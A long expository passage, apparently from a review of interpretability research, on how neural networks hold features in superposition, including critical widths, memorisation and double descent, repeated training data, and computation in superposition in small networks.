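We can learn little about layers with hundreds of dimensions from polygons in the plane. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model with up to 65,536 features. In their main experiment, $n$ is 10,000 and each feature is independently active on 0.5% of inputs, so $k$ is 50 on average. All features are equally important, and active ones take values between 0 and 2. Every training step uses a new batch of inputs.

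In narrow models, some features have directions of nearly equal, substantial length and the rest have almost no length, even though the features are statistically identical. As the width grows, more features join the first group, and beyond a critical width $m^*$ every feature has a direction of about the same length. Guo and colleagues call the regimes below and above $m^*$ partial and full representation. The share of represented features reaches 1 continuously, whereas single features jump suddenly in the small models.

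The critical width follows from comparing two costs. If the model drops a feature, it can do no better than output the feature's average, so the error is the feature's variance. The mean square of an active value is 4/3 and the feature is active on a share $k/n$ of inputs, which makes the cost about

$$\frac43\cdot\frac kn$$

whatever the width.

A represented feature is subject to interference instead. The variance of this interference would be about $k/m$ if active values were 1, but their mean square of 4/3 raises it to $\frac43\,k/m$. On the 99.5% of inputs where the feature is absent, the bias has to be negative enough to stop the interference from passing the ReLU. If the interference is normally distributed, the chance that it exceeds $t$ standard deviations falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. Interference above the threshold has to be about as rare as the feature itself, $k/n$, which requires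 $t^2=2\ln(n/k)$.

That bias also lowers the reading by $t$ standard deviations when the feature is present. A longer direction corrects this on average, but it stretches large values more than small ones, and for these feature values a quarter of the squared shift remains as error. The cost of representing the feature is therefore about

$$\frac kn\cdot\frac14\cdot 2\ln\frac nk\cdot\frac43\,\frac km=\frac23\cdot\frac kn\cdot\frac{k\ln(n/k)}{m}$$

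The two costs become comparable at a width of order $k\ln(n/k)$, the same expression as in compressed sensing. To find the exact point, one has to include the interference that each added feature causes for all the others. If the model represents a share $\rho$ of the features, only about $\rho k$ represented features are active at once. The total loss, as a fraction of the loss from dropping everything, is then

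$$(1-\rho)+\rho^2\,\frac{k\ln(n/k)}{2m}$$

This is smallest at $\rho=m/(k\ln(n/k))$, as long as that is below 1. Full representation therefore begins at

$$m^*=k\ln\frac nk$$

or 265 in the main experiment. The trained models in the full-representation regime have widths of 350 and above, so the estimate is decent. Across different values of $k$, the measured critical widths also line up once they are divided by $k\ln(n/k)$.

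The constant in front is less reliable than the scaling. It is 1 only for this distribution of feature values, and the formula implies that a wider spread of values raises the critical width, whereas in the experiments a wider spread lowers it. The full theory, solved numerically, reproduces the experimental trend.

### Full representation without separation

Superposition occurs on both sides of the transition. At width 350, about 29 features share each dimension, and narrower models also represent more features than they have dimensions. Guo and colleagues show why a model should never stop at $m$ perpendicular features if features are rare and independent. Placing an extra feature opposite an existing one avoids almost all the error that dropping the extra feature would cause, and adds error only when both are active. At $p=0.005$, the error avoided is about 200 times the error added.

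The formulas above also give the interference that remains at each width. The table shows the results for 10,000 features with 50 active. It gives interference relative to an average active value of 1, and loss as a fraction of the loss from dropping every feature.

| Width | Share of features represented | Features per dimension | Standard deviation of interference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
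| 66 | 25% | 38 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 132 | 50% | 38 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 265 | 100% | 38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 530 | 100% | 19 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1,060 | 100% | 9 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Below the critical width, widening a layer does not make its features easier to separate. Training uses the new dimensions to represent features it had previously dropped, so interference on the features already represented stays the same. In the trained models it may get slightly worse, because the measured number of features per dimension peaks near the critical width. Extra width reduces interference only after every feature has a direction. At the critical width, the loss for each feature is still half what it would be if the model had dropped it.

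Far below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so it grows in proportion to the number of active features, $k$, and hardly depends on the width, $m$. Far above the critical width, the loss falls as $1/m$, as has also been reported for language models, and grows roughly as $k^2$.

The size hypothesis therefore holds only in part in this model. A larger layer does eventually separate the features, but a small one also has no direction at all for many of them. No decoder can recover such a feature if it is independent of all the others. Guo and colleagues cite one result suggesting that features are also missing from language models. Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that the loss stopped falling at a floor if the width was below a critical value that scaled as $k\ln(n/k)$.

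Trained directions work slightly better than random ones. In a variant with equal-length directions, Guo and colleagues found that the mean squared overlap reached its theoretical minimum, and that in wider models the interference was lopsided, with fewer large positive values than a normal distribution would have. As in the pentagon, negative interference adds little to the loss because the ReLU removes it. The theory approximates the interference with a normal distribution, so it slightly overestimates the loss.

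The training objective can also change how much features overlap at a fixed width. In the small models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which are small changes chosen to cause large errors, more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training on such inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations 80% as large as the input, so separating features this way would probably be impractical.

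### Uneven frequencies

Some real features occur far more often than others. Guo and colleagues modelled this by making the activation probability of the $i$-th most frequent feature proportional to $i^{-\epsilon}$, so a larger $\epsilon$ makes the frequencies more uneven. When they held the average number of active features fixed, increasing $\epsilon$ raised the critical width and lowered the loss.

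The critical width rises because the rarest features are the last to get a direction. Dropping a feature increases the loss in proportion to the feature's frequency, so including a very rare one reduces the loss only slightly. But common features still interfere with its readout at full strength, and the bias has to suppress this interference on nearly every input. The model therefore needs more width before including the last few features lowers the loss overall.

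The loss falls because frequent features receive more of the space. Guo and colleagues measure this with the leverage score,

$$\ell_i=\hat w_i^{\mathsf T}(\hat W\hat W^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\hat w_i$$

where $\hat W$ contains the directions scaled to length 1. Like capacities, leverage scores lie between 0 and 1, and they add up to exactly $m$ if the directions span the space. They are never smaller than feature dimensionality for directions of equal length, a relation that Guo and colleagues credit to *Spectral Superposition* (2026) by Ivanov and colleagues, a theory of feature geometry based on the eigenvalues of such matrices.

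French and the dog, the only two features in a plane and 60° apart, each have a feature dimensionality of 0.8 because their directions overlap, but a leverage score of 1 because separate probes can read them exactly. For uncorrelated features of equal variance and equal length, the leverage score is the share of a feature's variance that the best linear readout explains. It is therefore the better measure of whether a researcher who can choose any probe could separate a feature, while feature dimensionality describes the overlap that affects the toy model's own tied readout.

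In models with uneven feature frequencies, more common features had higher leverage scores, shorter directions and less negative biases, because they had less interference to filter out. A dense feature in a language model might get an unusually clean direction for the same reason, though it would still add interference to all other features. The experiments cover only moderate unevenness. When frequencies follow a power law with an exponent up to about 1, features still divide into represented and dropped ones, but at an exponent of 2 their lengths vary continuously, with no clear transition. Word frequencies in text follow a power law with an exponent near 1, so if features are distributed like words, language models are near the limit of the range where the theory applies.

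### Overlap that helps

The assumption that features occur independently is the least realistic so far. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that tend to occur together end up perpendicular if there is room, even when the layer as a whole is in superposition. With less room they move close together, and with even less they merge. The model then represents the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ of two features $a$ and $b$ and loses their difference, so both are still partly represented but can't be told apart. Features that rarely occur together tend to take opposite directions.

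In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the synthetic features with words. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of text. The toy model had to compress and rebuild these lists. The word frequencies and correlations are real, but the researchers still know every feature.

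Overlap can help when two features always have the same value. A single dimension can hold both if each has the weight $1/\sqrt2$. When both have the value $f$, the reading of the first is $\tfrac12f$ from itself plus $\tfrac12f$ of interference from the second, which adds up to the correct value $f$. In general, if the feature values vary in only $m$ independent ways, a linear layer of width $m$ can rebuild them all, and interference supplies the part of each reading that the feature's own weight does not.

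This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its directions add up to $m$, whereas filtering out interference requires a squared length of about 1 for each represented feature. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, therefore favours helpful overlap, and so does a narrow layer. In the word experiment, related words formed clear clusters at width 200. The clusters weakened at width 800 and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

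For example, when "Beatles" was the only active word, the model failed almost completely to reconstruct it. In real passages, the model explained more than half of the word's variance, and in 81% of the passages containing it, the other words improved the reconstruction. The model was largely inferring "Beatles" from those other words, while the negative bias suppressed false positives in similar passages without it. As with "Christmas in July", the readout would probably fail on a text that mentions the band in an unusual context.

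Correlations also produced a circle of months, since January appears with December and February more often than with August. At width 1,000, the month directions formed a ring in their two main dimensions. No two were perpendicular, but a linear decoder still explained 98% of the variance of the months. As the layer widened further, the ring disappeared and the month directions became closer to perpendicular, while the Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement to greater widths. In a smaller synthetic experiment, twelve features with circular correlations also formed a ring at widths below 6, then opposite pairs as width grew, and each had its own dimension at width 12.

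The months in this experiment therefore support the size hypothesis, because their circle is a way of saving space. Other circles and maps exist because the network computes with them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. Its representations of the cities still contained their coordinates, which a linear probe recovered for held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

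Extra width would presumably not remove that map, because the task requires the coordinates. A circle in a language model could be of either kind. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether its arrangement matches how often the features occur together, but they leave separating the two explanations in realistic models to future work.

### Mixed neurons with width to spare

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that some neurons become polysemantic, responding to several features, even in models with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. A shortage of neurons therefore can't explain every case. Polysemantic neurons also arise because training starts from random weights, so two features may by chance begin with their largest weight on the same neuron. Regularisation that favours sparse activations, or noise, then strengthens that neuron's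 connection to both.

Such collisions, in which two features start out leaning toward the same neuron, are common even when a layer has more neurons than features. If each of 1,000 features starts out leaning toward one of 4,000 neurons at random, each of the 499,500 pairs of features has a 1/4,000 chance of colliding, which gives about 125 collisions on average. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, Lecomte and colleagues proved that a constant fraction of collisions produces polysemantic neurons. The number of neurons would have to exceed roughly half the square of the number of features to make even one collision unlikely.

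The effect was demonstrated in simplified models, so nobody knows how many of a language model's mixed neurons arose this way. Still, a mixed neuron on its own is weak evidence that a layer is too small.

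## When a model stores training examples instead of general features

The toy models so far had unlimited data, but a real training set is finite, and a network can lower its loss by memorising it. A language model would waste neurons if it reserved one for each passage it memorised, since at most one of the passages is present at a time. Properties that never occur together are ideal for superposition. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, therefore trained the toy model of superposition on a fixed set of $T$ examples and looked at what it stored.

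### Polygons of training examples

Their data have 10,000 equally important features, each absent with probability 0.999, so a typical example contains about ten. They rescaled every example to length 1, which makes memorising easier, and gave the model a width of 2 so they could plot the result.

With a small training set, the feature directions form a shapeless scatter. The activation vectors of the training examples, however, lie at the corners of a regular polygon. To measure this, Henighan and colleagues extended feature dimensionality, a feature's share of a dimension, to training examples. For an example $X_i$ with activation vector $h_i$, it is

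$$D_{X_i}=\frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2}$$

where $\hat h_i$ is $h_i$ scaled to length 1. In a regular polygon with $T$ corners, the squared cosines between one corner and all the corners add up to $T/2$. Each example therefore has a dimensionality of $2/T$, which is $m/T$ at this width, and the trained models matched this value.

Two dimensions are enough because the examples barely overlap. A pair of examples shares $10{,}000\times0.001^2=0.01$ active features on average, so about 99 pairs in 100 share none. Suppose that no two examples share a feature and that their activation vectors lie on a circle of radius $r$. When example $i$ is the input, the reading for a feature of example $j$ is that feature's value in example $j$, multiplied by $h_i\cdot h_j$. If the bias subtracts $r^2-1$ times the same value, the features of example $i$ itself come out exactly right.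 The features of its neighbours on the circle have to come out at zero or below, so that the ReLU removes them. This requires

$$r^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{T}\le r^2-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\cos(2\pi/T)}}$$

The radius must be at least 1.2 for five examples, 6.8 for thirty and 225 for a thousand. A plane can therefore hold any number of such examples if the computer has unlimited numerical precision, but the weights must grow as examples are added.

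With a large training set, the model instead represents five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and almost ignores the rest. Each of the five has noticeably less than ⅖ of a dimension, probably because the tiny directions of the other 9,995 add up in the denominator. Henighan and colleagues call the stored examples "datapoint features" and the pentagon's features "generalizing features". They propose that networks overfit when they use datapoint features, although they expect this theory to be too simple.

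The two models have the same width, and their training sets contain the same features, but only the model trained on more data gives any of those features a clean direction. Neither the size hypothesis nor the feature hypothesis explains this difference. A researcher who looked for features in the other model would find no clean directions and might wrongly blame its width.

### Where more data or more width hurts

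Between the two regimes, the test loss rises before it falls, so a model with more training data can do worse on new inputs. Statisticians call a similar pattern double descent. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019) describes how the test error of a growing model first falls, then climbs to a peak near the point where the model can fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again. In simulations with 512 training points in *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020), the peak came where the number of parameters matched the number of points. Only one set of weights lets a linear model of that size fit every point, and those weights may be extreme. Many sets work for a larger model, and training usually finds one with moderate weights. Adding training data to a large model can bring it back to the peak.

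Double descent is often strongest when the training labels contain errors, but the toy model has no such errors because its target is its input. Henighan and colleagues attribute the toy model's double descent to compression, because two numbers cannot encode 10,000 features without some error. The bump in test loss was still clear when they averaged over models trained on four random training sets for each $T$.

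They then varied $T$ and the width $m$ together, again training four models for each combination. More data raises test loss in some regions of the resulting map, and a wider layer raises it in others. The effect is strongest when weight decay is low. This complicates the size hypothesis, since widening a layer with a fixed training set need not improve it even when the layer is far too narrow for its features. The map doesn't isolate width, though, because each extra dimension also adds 10,000 weights.

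### Ten appearances per feature

Adam Jermyn repeated the width-2 experiment in a comment published with the paper. He found the same three regimes, but at different dataset sizes. His models left the clean polygons at about 100 examples instead of 700, and learned general features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Between those points, his test loss reached 5,000, whereas the original peak was about 1.01. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1, because every example has length 1. Neither he nor the original authors could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent when he used a tenth as many features, other loss functions, or a ReLU between the layers.

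Jermyn then tested two explanations for the switch to general features. The first was that the polygon of examples breaks down because it needs weights that are too large. If so, stronger weight decay should cause the switch at a smaller $T$, but it made no difference. The second was that a feature must appear several times, alongside different features, before the model can separate it from the others in the same example. Rarer features should then need proportionally more data. Jermyn varied how often features occur and found that the model switched when each feature had appeared roughly ten times, regardless of its frequency.

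The rule is only approximate. The original switch came at 5,000 examples, or five appearances per feature, while Jermyn's came at 20,000, or twenty appearances per feature. The curves for different frequencies also lined up less well in wider models.

### Memorising wins for much longer

Six months later, Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan corrected the earlier account in *Circuits Updates* (2023), a collection of notes that Anthropic asks readers to treat like informal remarks at a lab meeting. The messy regime had worried them because it seemed impossible to describe as linear features in superposition. After training models with many different learning rates, they concluded that the regime was an optimisation failure. Gradient descent has trouble finding good solutions in so few dimensions, and the original models had got stuck in poor ones.

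In the better-optimised models, memorising gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, where the best solution changes abruptly to the general one. Up to about 1,000 examples, the memorising model stores each example individually. Beyond that, too many examples share features for exact memorising to work, so the model stores clusters of examples with features in common.

A rough count makes such a late crossover plausible. Storing one example perfectly removes $1/T$ of the training loss, while a general feature accounts for about 1/10,000 of it, so five features remove at most 1/2,000. To reduce the loss by more than that, a model has to store more than five examples at $T=10{,}000$ and more than 250 at $T=500{,}000$. A model can also pack examples more tightly than features, because a stored example is always present at full strength and a high threshold can separate it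 from its neighbour on the circle. A feature's value varies from input to input, so the same threshold would delete all but its largest values. This estimate ignores weight decay and shared features, so it cannot predict the exact crossover.

At 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times, fifty times as often as Jermyn's rule of ten requires. The rule may therefore describe when gradient descent finds the general solution, not when that solution becomes the best one. His weight-decay test has the same limitation, because it shows what changes the point at which imperfectly trained models switch to general features. Better optimisation would then mean that models need more data to learn general features, since between 10,000 and 500,000 examples a model learns them only when it fails to reach the lowest training loss.

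Shi and colleagues point out that the toy model's maps of dropped, shared and dedicated dimensions show what training reached, which is not always the optimum. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an example from a model with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where every feature should get its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, 82% of the sparsest features appeared to be in superposition. After 8,000 steps, none were. Anthropic's researchers expect poor optimisation to be much less common in realistic models, which have far more dimensions.

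### Beyond the toy model

Other small networks store their training data directly. According to *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), an autoencoder trained to remove noise from five photographs of faces stored the photographs in the columns of its weight matrix. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025), image autoencoders with a fixed bottleneck of 128 dimensions memorised more when trained on less data.

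Larger models seem to memorise for longer. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that image generators with more parameters switch to generalising at a larger $T$. Near the switch they produce more spurious patterns, which in associative memory theory are states that match none of the stored examples. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) finds that double descent in language models begins when the information in the training data exceeds what the model can store. It suggests that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, and that this leads to generalisation.

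This is hard to reconcile with a switch that depends only on how often each feature appears. Jermyn's rule comes mainly from models of width 2, so capacity may matter more in realistic networks. If it does, enlarging a model without adding data could make its general features harder to find, the opposite of what the size hypothesis predicts.

The geometric picture explains deeper networks less well. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained networks with four layers of width 2,000 on staircase functions, such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, in which each term adds a variable to the previous one. They compared training on correct labels with training on randomly shuffled ones, which a network can only memorise. The dimensionality of training examples did not distinguish the two cases, although it should have if memorising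 always meant storing examples as in the toy model.

Göring and colleagues conclude that feature dimensionality and generalisation are not strongly correlated. With 20,000 examples and correct labels, a few features in the first layer had substantial dimensionality and the rest were near zero, as the toy model would suggest. In the final layer, the network trained on shuffled labels showed this pattern, while the one trained on correct labels had values spread over a wide range. Yet the test loss was 6.4 with shuffled labels and 0.0000002 with correct ones.

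Their experiment is good evidence against using either measure as a general test for memorising. It is weaker evidence about whether networks store examples in superposition. The toy model's features are known in advance, but nobody knows which properties, if any, the weight vectors in the later layers of these networks represent. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to transfer the formulas from an autoencoder to such a network.

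### Repeated text

Language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they are most likely to memorise passages that are repeated. Jermyn tested the equivalent in the toy model by including one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The model stored it next to four general features, where a fifth would normally have been. By the rough count above, five copies account for 1/6,000 of the training loss, more than the 1/10,000 for a general feature. Three copies would account for the same share as a general feature, and Jermyn saw no change in behaviour with two or three.

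Something similar happens in language models. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) took 90% of the training tokens from text that appeared only once and the rest from a small repeated subset. Repeating the subset a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny subset a great many times, but the damage peaked in between. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

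They explain this as a trade-off. The 800-million-parameter model has a typical loss of about 2.0 per token, and one half its size has about 2.2. If memorising reduces the loss to zero on the repeated 10% but uses up half of the model's capacity, the average is

$$0.9\times2.2+0.1\times0=1.98$$

which is still slightly below 2.0. With few repeats, the subset is too large to memorise, and with very many repeats it is so small that storing it takes little capacity.

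Memorising also damaged a general mechanism more than the overall loss would suggest. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When repeated data made up 3% of training, at the most harmful number of repeats, models scored as badly on a test for these heads as models 32% smaller, but their overall loss matched models at most 15% smaller. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, after several mentions of the Potters, a one-layer model trained on unique text gave the correct ending after "Pot" a probability above 97%, while the model trained with repeats gave it less than 4%. This is the closest known parallel to the missing corner of Jermyn's pentagon, although an induction head is a computation, not a direction in activation space.

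In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from 34 to 344 million parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The damage peaked at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. The repeated subset that did the most damage grew from about 50,000 tokens to 4.5 million, a ninetyfold increase for a tenfold increase in parameters. At the peak, the largest model's loss matched that of a model trained with only two thirds of the computing power and no repeats. This figure depends on a curve fitted to six models, so it is less certain than the existence of the peak. Chudnovsky and colleagues also derived a similar peak for linear regression with duplicated data, so the effect does not depend on anything specific to transformers.

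Larger models therefore seem vulnerable to memorising larger amounts of repeated text. But the harm occurs only when a subset of the data is repeated more than the rest. Earlier work that Chudnovsky and colleagues cite found that repeating an entire corpus up to about four times does almost no harm. Neither of the experiments with repeated subsets measured how many features the models represented or how much they overlapped.

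### Features during pre-training

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through the training of real language models. They used 32 snapshots of each of two models from Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available training checkpoints. They fitted a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that describes several sets of activations with one shared list of latents. Each latent has a separate direction vector for every snapshot, and a vector length near zero means the feature is absent at that stage.

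Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the models mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow each other. These are crude statistics of the whole corpus, so early training doesn't resemble the toy model with a small training set, which stores individual examples. Features that respond to the previous token formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features involved in copying mostly formed after step 10,000.

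Ge and colleagues also measured the feature dimensionality of the crosscoder's directions. The total first fell, then rose from around step 1,000, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They interpret this as the model compressing features left over from its random starting weights, which makes room for new ones. But the measurement depends on the dictionary. The larger model had a lower share, which they attribute to its dictionary being only a third the size.

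Jermyn's rule can't explain this timing. Pythia models process about two million tokens per step, so a feature present on one token in 1,000 appears about 2,000 times in the first step, well past the rule's threshold of ten. But most features take about a thousand steps to begin forming, so the delay must come from optimisation or from what the model has to learn first.

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) found a similar burst of early change in two small Pythia models. The rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold within the first 1% of training. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of the checkpoints, and more than half of these were present by step 1,000. In the smaller model, removing all 51 persistent features raised the loss by 0.90, while removing a similar number of narrower features had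 no measurable effect. The difference was smaller in the larger model, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.24 respectively.

Stecher and colleagues trained a separate SAE at each checkpoint and matched latents by when they were active. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) calls such matching error-prone, since an SAE's latents depend partly on its random starting point. A more basic problem is that the method could not have found datapoint features, even if the models had many. They counted a latent only if it was active on at least 0.5% of tokens, in text that the models had not seen in training. A latent for one memorised passage would be active too rarely to count, and the unseen text would not contain that passage.

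No published experiment seems to have varied both width and the number of training examples in a real language model while measuring its features, as the toy model experiment did. In the checkpoint studies, more data always comes with more training steps, so either could have produced a given feature. The repeated-data studies vary model size and repetition separately, but they change the total parameter count instead of width alone. Recent theoretical papers also often leave out the effects of limited data. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026), for example, assumes enough samples for the training loss to match the loss on the full distribution. A proper test would train models of several widths on training sets of several sizes, then run SAEs on both the training text and new text. Latents active only on passages from the training set would be the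 datapoint features.

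## What parameters add beyond width

A model can gain hundreds of millions of parameters without gaining any dimensions in which to hold features. Most experiments on model size increase width and parameter count together, so it is easy to confuse a model that is too narrow with one that has too few parameters.

### Counting the weights

Nearly all the weights in a transformer layer belong to a few matrices, which *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) lists by component. Attention, which moves information between tokens, normally uses four matrices of size $m \times m$. The feed-forward part maps the activation vector to $4m$ neurons and back again, which takes another $8m^2$ weights. For $L$ layers and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the parameter count is therefore about

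$$P \approx 12Lm^2 + 2Vm$$

The last term covers two embedding tables. One turns tokens into vectors, and the other turns the final vectors into predictions.

Pythia-410M, for example, has 24 layers of width 1,024. The first term of the formula gives 302 million parameters, and two tables of 50,304 rows bring the total to 405 million. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives the exact count as 405,334,016, so the small terms missing from the formula add about 0.3 million.

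| Layers | Width | Without embeddings | Embeddings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1,024 | 302 million | 103 million | 405 million |
| 48 | 1,024 | 604 million | 103 million | 707 million |
| 24 | 2,048 | 1,208 million | 206 million | 1,414 million |
| 6 | 2,048 | 302 million | 206 million | 508 million |

Doubling the depth doubles the first term but leaves the width of each layer unchanged. The first term quadruples if the width is doubled instead, as in the third row, which has the shape of Pythia-1.4B. The model in the last row has as many non-embedding parameters as the one in the first, but its vectors have twice as many dimensions.

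Total parameter counts can be misleading when researchers compare small models, because embeddings can make up most of the total. They account for 92% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model. From that model to the 1.4-billion-parameter one, width grows by a factor of 16, the total parameter count by about 100, and the non-embedding count by about 1,000.

The loss doesn't show whether a model lacks width or parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that, at a fixed number of non-embedding parameters, the loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. Only models with fewer than two layers or an extreme depth-to-width ratio clearly departed from the trend. So two models can predict text about equally well even if one has far less room for features in each vector.

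Extra depth might increase crowding. The 24 layers of Pythia-410M contain 98,304 feed-forward neurons, which all write into the same 1,024 dimensions. But later layers can erase features that the model no longer uses, so it isn't obvious how depth affects the number of active features.

### Storing a feature and computing one

A layer can store exponentially many features if few are active at once. Producing new features takes more resources than storing them. Suppose the diary network has to detect entries that are in French and also mention a dog. If each feature's value is 0 or 1, a neuron can do this exactly by adding the two values, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. Giving every useful combination its own neuron would require an enormous layer, so the size needed depends on how far combinations can share neurons.

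*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives nearly matching bounds for the following task. The input has $n$ features, each on or off, with at most two on at a time. The network must output $n'$ new features in a given order, each of which is on exactly when both input features in a specified pair are on. One architecture must handle every possible list of pairs, and only its parameters may change from list to list.

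The lower bound comes from counting. Different lists need different parameter settings, so the parameters must contain enough bits to say which list the network implements. Adler and Shavit prove that this takes at least on the order of

$$n'\log n' \text{ bits}$$

for any architecture and any activation function. The bound survives if the network gets a fixed share of a specified set of inputs wrong, provided that share is below one half. Turning it into a bound on width requires two more assumptions: a fixed number of layers with $m\times m$ matrices, and a fixed number of bits per parameter. The width must then be at least of order $\sqrt{n'\log n'}$. Equivalently, a network of width $m$ can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ new features.

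They also construct a network that does the task without errors at a width of order $\sqrt{n'}\log n'$, with on the order of $n'\log^2 n'$ parameters and a fixed number of layers. It assigns each new feature a small random set of neurons. Each neuron in the set for "French and dog" adds the two inputs and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 when both are on and 0 when only one is. The network reads the new feature by averaging over its set. Overlap between the sets causes faint false responses, which further thresholding removes. Input features that take part in many pairs need a different arrangement because they would activate too many sets at once.

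Suppose a network has 10,000 input features and must compute a result for each of a million specified pairs. There are 49,995,000 possible pairs, so specifying each one takes about 25.6 bits, and the whole list takes 25.6 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 12.8 million parameters, which would fill one square matrix of width about 3,600 or four of width about 1,800. Storing the million results requires much less width than computing them. With two active inputs, at most one result is on, and Vompa's formula for the simple readout gives a width of 153 at a tolerance of ½ and a failure rate of 1%. With a hundred times as many results, and enough inputs to supply the pairs, storage would need a width of 190, while the minimum width for computing would grow more than tenfold.

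In trained models, the parameter count is better understood as a ceiling on how many features a network computes, because some parameters may be redundant or serve other purposes. Adler and Shavit conclude that the count is a good estimator of that number, which would be too strong for trained models. Their bounds also apply only to simple on-off functions with very few active inputs. Allowing $k$ active inputs multiplies the width of the construction by order $k2^k\log n$, and $k2^k$ alone exceeds 10,000 at $k=10$. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter and the network may make errors, the proven minimum falls to order $n'$ bits.

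The lower bound also depends on being free to choose which pairs are on the list. Hänni and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues review, proved that a single layer can make every pair of $n$ inputs readable at a width of order $\log^8 n$, for a fixed error and a fixed number of active inputs. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's bound because the network is the same for every list, and the readout's weights select the pairs. The result has little practical use so far, since $\log_2^8 n$ is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

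Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable random layers already make all the pairs readable. So even if a probe can read "French and dog", the network may never have learned to compute that pair and may not use it.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have trained a network that had found such weights. Their network received 100 values, most of them zero, and had to apply a ReLU to each with only 50 neurons. If each neuron handled only one value, the network could compute 50 values perfectly and ignore the rest. Ignoring an active value adds ⅙ to the loss on average, so the average loss per active value would be 0.083, and the trained network's loss was lower.

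Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. Braun and colleagues had placed the 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and let a residual connection carry them past the neurons. Random directions at that width overlap by about 0.03, so a little of every input leaked into every output. In effect, the network had to fit

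$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the overlaps. When Bhagat and colleagues removed $M$, the advantage disappeared, and a network trained with $M$ lost it immediately after further training without it. The neurons' directions also lay mostly among the 50 strongest directions of $M$. This is good evidence that the network gained by fitting the leaked inputs, although, as Shi and colleagues note, the curves come from single runs. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network either.

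In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the leak and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, their network again learned half the functions and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The fourth power favours spreading the error. One error of 1 and four errors of ½ have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and ¼. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had this effect.

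The trained network's solution resembles the theoretical constructions. Each input strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto another input's set, the network's largest output switched to the second input in every case they tested. A network rebuilt from only the sets and three numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with about 28 times for networks that ignored half the inputs.

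So training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a tiny network with an unusual loss. Heimersheim worked on both papers, so the second is more a search for a setting where the effect is real than a rebuttal of the first. There is less evidence from language models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions a separate study in which the same two researchers perturbed large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in particular features. A network that computes in superposition over many layers would need some correction of this kind to stop errors from accumulating.

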